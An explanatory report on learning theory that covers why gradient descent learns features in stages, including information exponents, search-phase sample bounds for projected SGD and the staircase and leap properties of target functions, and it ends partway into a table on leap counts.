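# Staircase learning in gradient descent: why networks learn features one after another

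## What learning in steps means, and the tools needed to explain it

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It computes how the network's error, called the loss, would change with each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Often the loss barely changes for a long time, drops quickly, then levels off again, and with each drop the network learns another feature of its task. This loss curve is called a staircase, and its flat stretches are called plateaus. For some simple networks, theory now predicts which feature the network learns first and how much data it needs to learn each one.

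Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, plot a clean example. Each input is a list of 100 coordinates, every one +1 or −1 at random. The network has to reproduce the function

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄,

which depends on only 14 of the 100 coordinates, and nothing in the training set-up reveals which 14. A two-layer network with 300 hidden neurons learns the four terms one after another. Writing d for the number of coordinates, it finds z₁ after roughly d steps, the product of five after about d³, the product of nine after about another d³, and the product of fourteen after about d⁴. Each term adds 1 to the average squared error until the network fits it, so an ideal version of the curve steps down from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

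The usual explanation of a plateau is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. The loss x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, where moving along x raises the loss and moving along y lowers it. Gradient descent multiplies y by the same factor at every step, so y takes as many steps to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1. But the first increase lowers the loss by about 0.01, and the second lowers it by about 0.99. A plot of the loss therefore shows a plateau followed by a steep drop, even though y grows at a steady rate throughout.

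In saddle-to-saddle learning, training leaves one saddle and then passes close to the next. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain this in the same way for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if it can be expressed with few hidden units. They also use the data and the initial weights to predict how many plateaus appear and how long they last. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results cover linear networks and some two-layer networks on specific data, but no proof yet covers the whole course of training in deeper networks. A sharp drop in the loss can also come from gradual changes inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites experiments in which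 many attention heads changed gradually and only their summed effect looked sudden.

### Early evidence

Theorists began analysing plateaus in the 1990s. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design, and derived exact equations for the student's progress when the number of inputs is very large. With three hidden units in each network, the student's error soon reaches a plateau near 0.0203, where each student unit resembles all three teacher units equally. This arrangement is a saddle. Tiny differences left over from the random start slowly grow until each student unit specialises in one teacher unit, and then the error falls towards zero. For small learning rates, the time on the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

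That plateau comes from a symmetry among the hidden units, which requires more than one unit. Networks with a single hidden unit also have long plateaus, so this symmetry cannot explain every plateau.

The other early strand is experimental and concerns what a network learns first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019, often cited as Kalimeris et al.), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ordinary networks on two-way classification tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 or animals from objects. They measured how much of the network's success could be explained by a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds up the pixels. To do this, they took the information that the network's answers carry about the true label and subtracted the information that remains once the linear classifier's answers are known. Early in training almost none remains,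 so the linear classifier accounts for nearly all of the network's success.

On one task, separating the first five classes of the image collection CIFAR-10 from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 0.80 of the network's information at the end of the early phase. A random classifier carrying as much information about the labels accounted for 0.31. The comparison slightly favors the linear classifier, because many linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the experimenters picked the one that best fitted the network, but the gap is still large. In later training the networks kept what they had in common with the linear classifier and added to it. The experiment establishes that learning went from simple to complex, but not that it formed a staircase. Nakkiran and colleagues expected the phases to overlap in practice.

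### Three orders that are easy to confuse

"Simple before complex" can refer to the statistics of the inputs, to the structure of the function a network has to learn, or to the strength of the signals.

The order of statistics runs from the mean, to the covariance (how pairs of coordinates vary together), to dependence among three or more coordinates. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) built two classes of synthetic inputs that differ in all three. During training, they tested the network on simplified data in which the classes differed only in the mean, or only in the mean and covariance. The network learned to use the mean first, then the covariance, then the rest, with long plateaus in between. The same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10 also learned the Gaussian part of the data before the non-Gaussian part, but its loss fell smoothly, so learning can follow an order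 without visible stairs in the loss.

Denoising is the purest setting for studying this order because it involves no labels. We mix a data point x₀, such as an image, with Gaussian noise z to get x = e⁻ᵗx₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z, where a larger t means more noise. The network receives x and learns to predict z, with the squared error as its loss. To predict well, it must learn what clean data look like. For example, if neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, a lone bright pixel is probably noise. A diffusion model, the kind of image generator built on this idea, starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise little by little. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) point out in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* that a network can denoise only by using the statistics of its training data, so we can ask at any point in training which statistics it is using.

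In the staircase of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, the inputs are independent coin flips with no structure to learn, so the order of learning comes entirely from the target function. If the target is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, online training needs about d³ steps, because it has to find all four coordinates at once. If the target also includes the terms z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₂z₃, about d steps are enough, because each coordinate makes the next one easier to find. Both targets have degree four, but they differ in their leap, the largest number of new coordinates that training must find at once.

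The order in which a network learns features can also depend on their strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies, and they learn the waves in decreasing order of their coefficients. The waves are all the same kind of feature, and only the size of their coefficients determines the order.

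Real data mix the three causes. In photographs, the correlations between nearby pixels are both low-order and strong, so if a network learns them first, we can't tell which property is responsible. We can separate the causes in the solvable models. If the strengths stay fixed as d grows, changing a signal's strength multiplies the data or computation needed to learn it by a constant, while changing the order of the statistic can change the power of d with which that requirement grows.

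### Online and projected SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few samples at a time. Online SGD, the version most of the theory uses, draws one fresh sample for each step. The number of steps therefore equals the number of samples, so a result about training time is also a result about how much data training needs.

Projected SGD, also called spherical SGD, is online SGD that rescales the weight vector w to length one after every step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new sample. The algorithm first removes the part of g that points along w, which could only change the length of w:

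G = g − (g·w) w.

Then it takes a step and rescales:

w′ = w − (δ/d) G,  new w = w′/‖w′‖.

With δ of order one, dividing the step size by d lets w travel an appreciable distance in d steps while no single sample moves it far. An input with d coordinates of typical size 1 has length about √d, and in the models considered here, so does the gradient from a single sample. Nearly all of that length is noise, so one step moves w by about δ/√d in a more or less random direction. The squared lengths of random moves add, so d steps produce a squared displacement of about δ².

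Papers differ in how they write the step. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, whose theorems underlie much of this field, use δ/d, with N as their letter for the dimension, and so do Bardone and Goldt. Bardone and colleagues write the whole step as one symbol, η. The convention from here on is δ/d, and the conversion is

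η = δ/d.

The 100-coordinate run above had a step of 0.4/d, so δ = 0.4 and η = 0.004. Saad and Solla also use η, but they divide it by the dimension, so their η corresponds to δ here.

Comparing theorems requires converting between δ and η. For n samples, Ben Arous and colleagues guarantee success when δ is well above d/n and well below √(d/n), provided n is large enough for the task. Dividing by d gives a range for η between 1/n and 1/√(nd), which is what Bardone and colleagues state for a single hidden direction. Their theorem on two hidden directions also uses the symbol η, but gives the range for δ.

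### Why a random start is almost blind

In the simplest models, the data contain one special direction, a unit vector v, and training succeeds if w turns towards it. The overlap w·v measures progress. It is 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that v is the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of w. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 because w has length one, and no coordinate is special in a random vector, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√d. For d = 10,000, the overlap is about 0.01, an angle of roughly 89.4 degrees. Even a lucky start does not help much, because an overlap of 0.5 would be fifty standard deviations above the mean.

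Weak recovery means reaching an overlap that stays above some fixed positive number, such as 0.1, however large d becomes. The search phase is the part of training before that point, and the descent phase is the part after it, when the overlap climbs towards 1. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the descent takes at most about d steps. In all but the easiest tasks, the search takes so much longer that its share of the data approaches 100 per cent as d grows. The search phase is the plateau of a single unit, where w is turning towards v but the overlap is still too small to lower the loss noticeably.

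### Cumulants and Hermite polynomials

How long the search lasts depends on what marks v out from the other directions. Cumulants give a way to say this precisely. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance or, for pairs of coordinates, the covariance. Higher cumulants measure dependence within larger groups, after subtracting whatever smaller groups already explain. For a single variable x with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is

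E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])²,

where E stands for the average. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has E[x⁴] = 3, so its fourth cumulant is 0. In fact all cumulants of a Gaussian above order two vanish.

Now let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, like the standard Gaussian, and its third cumulant is 0 by symmetry. But x⁴ is always 1, so the fourth cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2. If the data follow this distribution along v and are standard Gaussian in every other direction, only the fourth and higher cumulants depend on v, not the mean or the covariance.

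Such a trace is very faint from a random start. When we project the data onto a w that has overlap α with v, the fourth cumulant of the projection is −2α⁴, or −0.00000002 at α = 0.01. If v had instead stood out by an extra variance of 1, the projection would have an excess variance of α², or 0.0001, which is five thousand times larger in magnitude.

Hermite polynomials turn this comparison into a general method. The first four are

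h₁(z) = z
h₂(z) = z² − 1
h₃(z) = z³ − 3z
h₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the standard Gaussian, which means the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z) is 0 whenever j and k differ. For h₁ and h₃, for example, the average is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. When j = k, the average is k!, which gives 1, 2, 6 and 24 for the four polynomials above. We can therefore split a function f into orthogonal Hermite parts, and its k-th Hermite coefficient, E[f hₖ], gives the weight of the k-th part.

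Data also have Hermite coefficients. The kth is the average of hₖ over the data's projection onto v. For the ±1 variable, the first three are 0 and the fourth is 1 − 6 + 3 = −2, which is also its fourth cumulant. Some papers divide hₖ by √k! so that its square averages 1. Bardone and Goldt define the polynomials that way, but their value of −2 for the ±1 variable matches the undivided form, which this report uses from here on.

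What makes these polynomials so useful for training is a rule about two directions. If x is standard Gaussian and w and v are unit vectors, then

E[hₖ(w·x) hₖ(v·x)] = k! (w·v)ᵏ,

and the average is zero when the two orders differ. A feature of order k thus enters the average loss multiplied by the k-th power of the overlap. The whole loss becomes a power series in w·v, and the order of its first non-zero term, the information exponent, determines how long the search phase lasts.

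## How projected SGD finds one hidden direction

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the information exponent determines how long the search takes in tasks with one hidden direction v, provided the average loss depends on the weight vector w only through the overlap m = w·v. We can write such a loss as φ(m). Standard Gaussian inputs often lead to a loss of this form because their distribution is the same in every direction, so only the angle between w and v can matter.

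### The information exponent

The information exponent k is the order of the first derivative of φ that is not zero at m = 0:

φ′(0) = φ″(0) = … = φ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(0) = 0,  φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0) < 0.

When the overlap m is near zero, the loss is therefore about φ(0) − c·mᵏ, where c is positive and must not shrink towards zero as d grows. With d = 1,000, a random start has an overlap of about 0.03. That lowers the loss by 0.03c if k = 1, by 0.001c if k = 2, and by 0.000001c if k = 4.

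The theorems need two assumptions. First, φ must decrease throughout the range from m = 0 to m = 1, so that gradient descent on the average loss would reach v from any positive overlap. The loss on individual samples can still have any number of dips and bumps. Second, the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on one sample and the average gradient, must be limited. Its length may be about √d, but the variance of its component along v must stay below a fixed constant.

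Learning from labelled examples shows where k comes from. Suppose the inputs x are standard Gaussian, the label is f(v·x) plus some noise, and the network predicts f(w·x) with the same function f. Let cⱼ be the j-th Hermite coefficient of f. Expanding the squared error and applying the rule for Hermite polynomials along two directions gives

φ(m) = 2 Σⱼ (cⱼ²/j!)(1 − mʲ) + the variance of the label noise.

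No term in this sum can rise with m, so φ falls as m goes from 0 to 1, and k is the order of the first non-zero coefficient after the constant one. The functions z and z³ both have k = 1, as do the sigmoid and the ReLU, two standard neural network nonlinearities. But z³ − 3z is the Hermite polynomial h₃, so it has k = 3 and is much harder, even though it is the difference of two easy functions. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a less obvious example, z² exp(−z²), which has k = 4 because its odd coefficients vanish by symmetry and its second coefficient happens to be zero.

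The exponent also depends on the network. If the labels come from f but the network uses a different function g, the loss becomes

φ(m) = C − 2 Σⱼ (cⱼ(f) cⱼ(g)/j!) mʲ,

where C is a constant. An order now counts only if both functions contain it, and the same double condition will return for denoisers. Ben Arous and colleagues work through the case φ(m) = C − am² − bm⁴:

- If a and b are both positive, k = 2 and training finds v.
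- If a = 0 because one of the functions lacks the second-order term, and b is positive, k = 4 and training needs far more data.
- If a = 1 and b = −1, the loss is lowest at m = 1/√2. Training finds the hidden direction about as quickly as in the first case, then stops 45 degrees away from it.
- If a is negative, zero overlap is a local minimum and w stays there.

In the extreme case, the labels are z² − 1 and the network is linear. The two functions have no order in common, so φ is constant and w moves randomly over the sphere without converging to v.

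### Drift against noise

We can derive the cost of the search from the size of a single step. On the sphere, the gradient of the average loss is φ′(m)(v − mw), and its component along v is φ′(m)(1 − m²). For small m this is proportional to −mᵏ⁻¹. A step of size δ/d therefore raises the overlap, on average, by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹. We call this average motion the drift. Leaving out constants and treating the steps as continuous time gives

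dm/dt = (δ/d) mᵏ⁻¹,  m(0) = 1/√d.

For k = 1 the overlap grows at a constant rate and reaches a fixed value after about d/δ steps. For k = 2 it grows exponentially, so it needs about (d/δ) log d steps to make up the factor of √d. For k ≥ 3 we separate the variables and integrate:

m(0)⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ − m(t)⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ = (k − 2) δt/d.

The first term on the left is d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ², and the second is negligible once m has reached a fixed size. The search therefore takes about

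t ≈ (d/δ) d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² = dᵏᐟ²/δ steps.

If δ could stay at a constant value such as 1, the search would cost dᵏᐟ² samples. This would be the answer if every step followed the average gradient. A real step follows the gradient on one sample, and its noise also moves the overlap, by a random amount of about δ/d. Over n steps these random moves add up to about √n·δ/d. To keep this below the initial overlap of 1/√d we need

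nδ²/d ≪ 1, or δ ≪ √(d/n).

So the drift needs n to be at least dᵏᐟ²/δ, and the noise keeps δ below √(d/n). Substituting the largest allowed δ gives n ≥ dᵏᐟ²√(n/d), which simplifies to

n ≥ dᵏ⁻¹.

At this threshold, δ is about d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² and the step size η = δ/d is about d⁻ᵏᐟ². For k = 4 and d = 1,000, δ must be about 0.001. Each step is then a thousand times smaller than the drift alone would allow, so the search takes a thousand times as many steps, d³ instead of d².

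The same conditions explain the range of workable step sizes. The lower limit on δ quoted earlier, d/n, only ensures that n steps can cover the distance to v. For k ≥ 3, the steps must also carry w across the plateau, which raises the lower limit to dᵏᐟ²/n. This equals the upper limit, √(d/n), when n = dᵏ⁻¹. With fewer samples, no step size satisfies both limits.

We can check the exponent without choosing a step size. Near the start, each step contributes a signal of mᵏ⁻¹ = d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and noise of order one, both multiplied by δ/d. Ignoring this shared factor, after n steps the signal has grown to n·d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and the noise to √n. They are equal when n = dᵏ⁻¹.

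Rescaling w to length one also shrinks the overlap, so *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) splits each step into drift, random noise and normalisation error. Each step adds a vector of length δ/√d, mostly perpendicular to w. This lengthens w by a factor of about 1 + δ²/(2d), and rescaling divides the overlap by the same factor. Rescaling therefore removes about δ²m/d of overlap per step, while the drift adds δmᵏ⁻¹/d, so the overlap grows on average only if δ is below mᵏ⁻². At the start this again means δ < d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ². Without any signal, noise and rescaling balance at an overlap of about 1/√d, the typical value for a random vector.

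### What the theorems guarantee

The rough calculation gives the right powers of d, and Ben Arous and colleagues proved them up to logarithms. Their Theorem 1.3 guarantees success: for a suitable δ, the overlap tends to 1 if n is much larger than

- d, for k = 1
- d log² d, for k = 2
- dᵏ⁻¹ log² d, for k ≥ 3.

Theorem 1.4 gives the matching conditions for failure. The overlap stays close to zero for the whole run if n is much smaller than d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3. The gap between these thresholds and those for success is at most a factor of log² d, and Ben Arous and colleagues expect the lower thresholds to be the true ones. For k ≥ 3, the extra logarithms come from the rescaling step. To control it, the proof shrinks δ by a factor of log d, which increases the required number of samples by a factor of log² d.

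For d = 1,000, and with all constant factors left out, the formulas give these numbers:

| k | Samples if only the drift mattered (δ = 1) | Training fails well below | Training succeeds well above | Largest δ, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 48,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 32,000 | 1 million | 48 million | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 billion | 48 billion | 0.001 |

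The constants can be large, so the numbers are useful for comparing rows and less so as forecasts for a particular task.

For k = 1, the condition is "much larger than d" because a constant multiple of d samples is enough for weak recovery, but in some tasks no method can fully recover v with so few. For example, if the task is to estimate the mean v of a Gaussian cloud, the average of αd samples has an overlap of √(α/(1 + α)) with v, which is 0.89 for α = 4 and approaches 1 only as α grows.

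For k ≥ 3, the failure theorem covers only steps with δ up to about √(d/n). If δ is only assumed to be bounded, its argument rules out success only with up to about dᵏᐟ² samples. This left open whether larger steps could succeed with fewer than about dᵏ⁻¹ samples. Barzilai and Shamir answered much of this question for ordinary SGD, which does not rescale the weights. They proved that it needs about dᵏ⁻¹ samples, up to logarithmic factors, for every step size η up to roughly 1/√d. The earlier analysis required η below about d⁻ᵏᐟ².

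Barzilai and Shamir's result also covers networks with one hidden layer, even if the number of hidden units is a large power of d, so extra width does not get around the bound. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a bounded target function and a loss that depends only on the correlation between prediction and label. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to the weights w. If those multiples were fixed numbers, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with v, relative to its length, would stay near 1/√d. The multiples actually depend on the data, but the proof shows that the weights still behave much like this random walk as long as the signal is weak and no rare, huge gradients dominate.

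### Why the plateau ends abruptly

Theorem 1.5 limits the descent to about d steps for every k. Descending this fast requires a δ of order one, since the drift moves the overlap by at most about δ/d per step. If we keep the small δ that the search needed, the descent takes about d/δ steps, or dᵏᐟ² for k ≥ 3. Either way, the descent is short compared with the search. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the search takes about a billion samples and the descent at most about a million. For k = 2, however, the search is longer only by a factor of about log d, or about 7 here, so the descent still takes a noticeable share of the run.

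The drift equation also gives the shape of the curve. For k ≥ 3 its solution is

m(t) = m(0) / (1 − t/T)^(1/(k−2)),

where T is the length of the search. The growth feeds on itself, because a larger overlap produces a larger gradient. For k = 4, the first doubling of the overlap takes three quarters of the search, the second takes three quarters of what remains, and so on. With d = 1,000, the overlap rises from 0.03 to only 0.045 in the first half of the run. It reaches 0.1 after 90 per cent of the run and about 0.3 after 99 per cent.

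For a target with only a fourth-order term, the loss falls in proportion to m⁴. At an overlap of 0.1 it has fallen by 0.01 per cent of its total drop, and at 0.3 by about 1 per cent. Nearly all the visible improvement therefore happens in the last hundredth of the run. Someone who stopped training 90 per cent of the way through would see a flat line and might conclude that the network had learned nothing. For k = 1 the drift has full strength from the beginning, so there is no such plateau.

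Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations with d = 3,000. They used 300,000 samples to train on the phase-retrieval function z² (k = 2) and 90 million to train on z³ − 3z (k = 3). They ran each case four times from random starts, and the search used nearly all the samples. The runs left the plateau at different times and did not closely follow the curve for noise-free training. We would expect this if the noise and the initial overlap are similar in size, because luck in the early steps then changes how long the search lasts.

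When training started at an overlap of 0.5 instead, with 1.5 million samples for each function, all runs converged quickly and stayed close to the noise-free curve. The third-order function was no longer much harder than the second-order one. Another simulation trained on z³, z² and z³ − 3z, which have exponents 1, 2 and 3 respectively, with the same inputs and hidden direction. The time to find the direction differed greatly between them. All of these runs used a single value of the dimension d, so they show the plateau and the sudden descent but do not test the power of d, which comes from the proofs.

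### From the mean to a fourth-order tensor

The exponent k often matches the order of the statistic that reveals the hidden direction. Suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, and training maximises the likelihood of the data. If one cluster is larger, the overall mean points along v, so k = 1. If the clusters are equally large, the mean is zero and only the covariance reveals v, so k = 2.

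A covariance spike gives the same exponent without any clusters. Let the data have mean zero and covariance I + λvvᵀ, which means variance 1 + λ along v and variance 1 in every other direction. Finding v is the simplest case of principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For the loss −(w·x)², the average is

φ(m) = −1 − λm².

So k = 2, and between d log d and d log² d samples are enough to find the spike. The drift is 2λm(δ/d) near the start. Halving λ halves the drift and, at the same δ, doubles the search time, but the power of d does not change. The data need not be Gaussian, because this loss uses only the covariance. The proof requires only a bound on the tenth moments of the coordinates.

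Phase retrieval has the same exponent for a different reason. Here a detector measures the strength of v·x but not its sign, much as a light sensor records brightness and loses the phase of the wave. With f(z) = z², the only Hermite coefficient that matters is c₂ = 2, and the formula gives

φ(m) = 4(1 − m²) + the variance of the label noise.

Since v and −v produce identical measurements, training can recover the direction only up to its sign. For the related function |z|, Ben Arous and colleagues cite a sharper result by Tan and Vershynin, who showed that order d log d samples suffice without rescaling the weights, from any starting point, even one with zero overlap. This supports the view that the second logarithm in the general theorem comes from the method of proof.

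For a fourth-order example, let each sample be a tensor with four indices, an array of d⁴ numbers. The entry at position (i, j, k, l) is λvᵢvⱼvₖvₗ plus independent noise of variance 1. For λ = 1 and d = 1,000, a typical signal entry is about 0.000001, a millionth of the noise. We look for the w that best matches the tensor, using the loss −Σ Yᵢⱼₖₗ wᵢwⱼwₖwₗ. The noise averages out and leaves

φ(m) = −λm⁴.

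This gives k = 4, so SGD needs about d³ tensors. With unlimited computing time, about d tensors are enough to find v, and the best efficient methods need about d², so the d³ requirement comes from this way of training. If each sample also contains a noisy matrix with the signal vvᵀ, the exponent of the combined loss drops to 2, and SGD needs only about d log² d samples. The second-order signal brings w close to v, so SGD no longer has to rely on the fourth-order signal alone.

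### Where the result applies

The theorems assume that the starting overlap is positive, which is true of half of random starts. For even k this assumption is harmless, because φ is usually symmetric and a negative start leads to −v. For odd k a negative start is a problem. The drift pushes the overlap up towards zero, but for k ≥ 3 the drift fades on the way, so noise has to carry w across. If the overlap is exactly zero at the start, it could stay there forever unless the noise along v has some minimum strength, which the theorems do not assume.

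They also treat the length of the hidden vector as known, so training can stay on the sphere. Ben Arous and colleagues expected a similar classification without this restriction, and Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound supports that expectation.

The exponent describes what happens as d grows with the target function fixed, so it can be misleading at a given d when some coefficients are small. For example, f = h₃ + εh₁ has exponent 1 for every non-zero ε, but its drift near the start is proportional to 2ε² + 36m². With d = 1,000 and m² = 0.001, the linear term dominates only if ε is larger than about 0.13. For smaller ε, the early part of the search looks like a problem with k = 3.

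Each step in the theorems uses one fresh sample. Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples, as Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*. Averaging the gradient over a batch reduces the noise, and the step size can grow in proportion to the batch. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, batches of a million samples cut the search from about a billion steps to about a thousand, but the total is still about a billion samples. Beyond a batch size of dᵏᐟ², here a million, the number of steps stops falling and extra samples are wasted. Other changes to the algorithm can reduce the number of samples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) cites a smoothed version of SGD that needs only about dᵏᐟ² samples, and versions that use each sample twice can need even fewer.

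The information exponent's prediction also requires inputs from a fixed distribution. Rajaraman and Han studied interactive SGD, which chooses its own inputs near its current guess and receives a noisy reward f(v·x). They assume that f never decreases, so its information exponent is 1. For f(z) = z³ with inputs of length about one, passive SGD needs about d⁴ samples, while interactive SGD needs about d³. The exponent predicts neither number because the signal from such short inputs shrinks as d grows, and because interactive SGD changes its inputs as it learns.

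Finally, there is only one direction to find. With several directions, the weight vectors can interfere with each other or settle on the same one. For P nearly perpendicular directions and k ≥ 3, *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) cites a requirement of about P·dᵏ⁻¹ samples, so finding the directions together is no easier than finding them one at a time.

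## Target functions whose simple parts lead to the complex ones

When a target depends on several hidden directions, finding one of them can make the next much easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, named this effect after the function

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂⋯zₖ,

where the inputs are ±1 and each term adds one coordinate to the term before it. In their usage the staircase is the target function and not the shape of the loss curve.

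In one experiment, a five-layer ResNet (a network whose layers add their output to their input) was trained on each of two targets with 30 input coordinates. One target was the staircase with ten terms, and the other was only its last term, z₁z₂⋯z₁₀. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the last term alone, even though the staircase contains it.

To see how the network succeeded, they tracked how much of each product its output contained. Like Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs, products of distinct coordinates are orthogonal on ±1 inputs, and every function of those inputs is a weighted sum of them. The network learned z₁ first, then z₁z₂, and so on up to the product of ten coordinates.

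A target has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more coordinates in it, the target also contains that product with one of its coordinates removed. Abbe and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn such targets in polynomial time, but their proof is for a network that has sparse random connections, squares the input to each neuron, and is trained one neuron at a time. They also did not determine which power of d the running time follows.

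### How one coordinate makes the next visible

The gradient of a single neuron explains the difference between the two targets. Let the neuron compute σ(w·x), with every weight about 1/√d in size at the start, and ignore the influence of other neurons. The average push on the weight wᵢ is then proportional to

E[f(x) σ′(w·x) xᵢ],

where f is the target.

For f = z₁z₂z₃z₄, multiplying by x₁ leaves z₂z₃z₄, because z₁² = 1. The push on w₁ is therefore the correlation between σ′(w·x) and z₂z₃z₄, which to leading order is a constant times w₂w₃w₄. For d = 100 this is about 0.001. For a coordinate outside the target, the product contains five weights and the push is about 0.00001. The gradient is larger on the target's coordinates, but still very small. Abbe and colleagues calculated in 2023 that, in general, a product of k coordinates gives a push of about d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² on its own coordinates and d⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᐟ²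 on the others.

Now take the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. If we keep the largest push on each weight and set the constants to 1, we get

dw₁/dt = 1
dw₂/dt = w₁
dw₃/dt = w₁w₂
dw₄/dt = w₁w₂w₃,

where one unit of t stands for about d steps. The first weight grows at full speed from the beginning. As it grows, it strengthens the push on w₂, and both together strengthen the push on w₃. Starting from zero, the solution is w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2, w₃ = t⁴/8 and w₄ = t⁸/128. At t = 1 the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008, and soon afterwards the fourth is large too. The time this takes does not depend on d, so the number of steps is proportional to d.

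For the single product, each weight grows at a rate set by the product of the other three weights, which are all small. If all four weights equal m, then dm/dt = m³, which is the drift equation for a single direction with information exponent 4. Online SGD then needs about d³ steps.

### Merged staircases

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) characterizes almost completely which targets wide two-layer networks can learn from ±1 inputs with a number of samples proportional to d. A target has the merged-staircase property if we can order its terms so that each one adds at most one coordinate that no earlier term contains.

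The new condition lets separate chains of terms join. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ satisfies it because the last term adds no new coordinate. This target fails the 2021 definition, which would require a product of three coordinates. But z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ fails both because z₃ and z₄ first appear in the same term.

In the proof, d grows while the number of relevant coordinates stays fixed. In this limit, the initial weights, which are about 1/√d, go to zero, and training follows an equation that doesn't contain d. Abbe and colleagues proved that order d samples are enough exactly when this limiting equation can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In a simulation of a four-term staircase with only 100 coordinates and 100 neurons, the equation closely matched the network's training until convergence.

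The limiting equation shows why the property is necessary. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the pushes on the second and third weights are

dw₂/dt = w₁w₃,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂.

Both weights start at zero, so neither can move. In a real network, they start near 1/√d and grow exponentially once w₁ is large. This rough calculation suggests that the growth takes about log d units of time, so this target misses the order-d condition only by a logarithmic factor. A term that brings in three new coordinates misses it by a factor of d.

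The property is also nearly sufficient. If we fix the terms of a merged staircase and draw their coefficients at random, order d samples are enough with probability one. The exceptions come from symmetry, as in

z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄.

This function stays the same if we swap z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ at the same time. In the limiting equation each neuron therefore keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, and the network must give z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient c. The target's coefficients for these terms are 1 and 0, so they contribute at least (1 − c)² + c² ≥ 1/2 to the squared error. The terms z₂z₄ and z₁z₄ also contribute at least 1/2, so the error starts at 4 and never falls below 1. Almost any small change to the target's coefficients breaks the symmetry and removes this obstacle.

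Plain staircases with one nested chain have no such exceptions, and the theorem covers them for a wide range of smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their input. For general merged staircases, the main proof uses the activation (1 + x)ᴸ with degree L = 2⁸ᴾ, where P is the number of relevant coordinates. When P = 4, L is over four billion. The theorem therefore shows that order d samples can be enough, but not that a standard network would need only a reasonable multiple of d.

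Even so, the network needs far fewer samples than a linear method. A linear method fits only the weights on a fixed set of features, and for a target of degree k it needs at least about dᵏ samples, whether or not the target has simpler terms. For the four-term staircase, it needs at least about d⁴ samples, while the network needs order d.

### Counting leaps

The leap extends this analysis to targets that are not merged staircases. For each ordering of the target's terms, we count the new coordinates that each term introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest of these largest counts over all orderings. Merged staircases are the targets with leap 1. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate adds the degree of its polynomial to the count. So h₃(z₁) has leap 3, the same as its information exponent.

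In 2023 Abbe and colleagues conjectured that online SGD needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithms. A few examples show how the count works:

| Inputs | Target | New coordinates, in the best order | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
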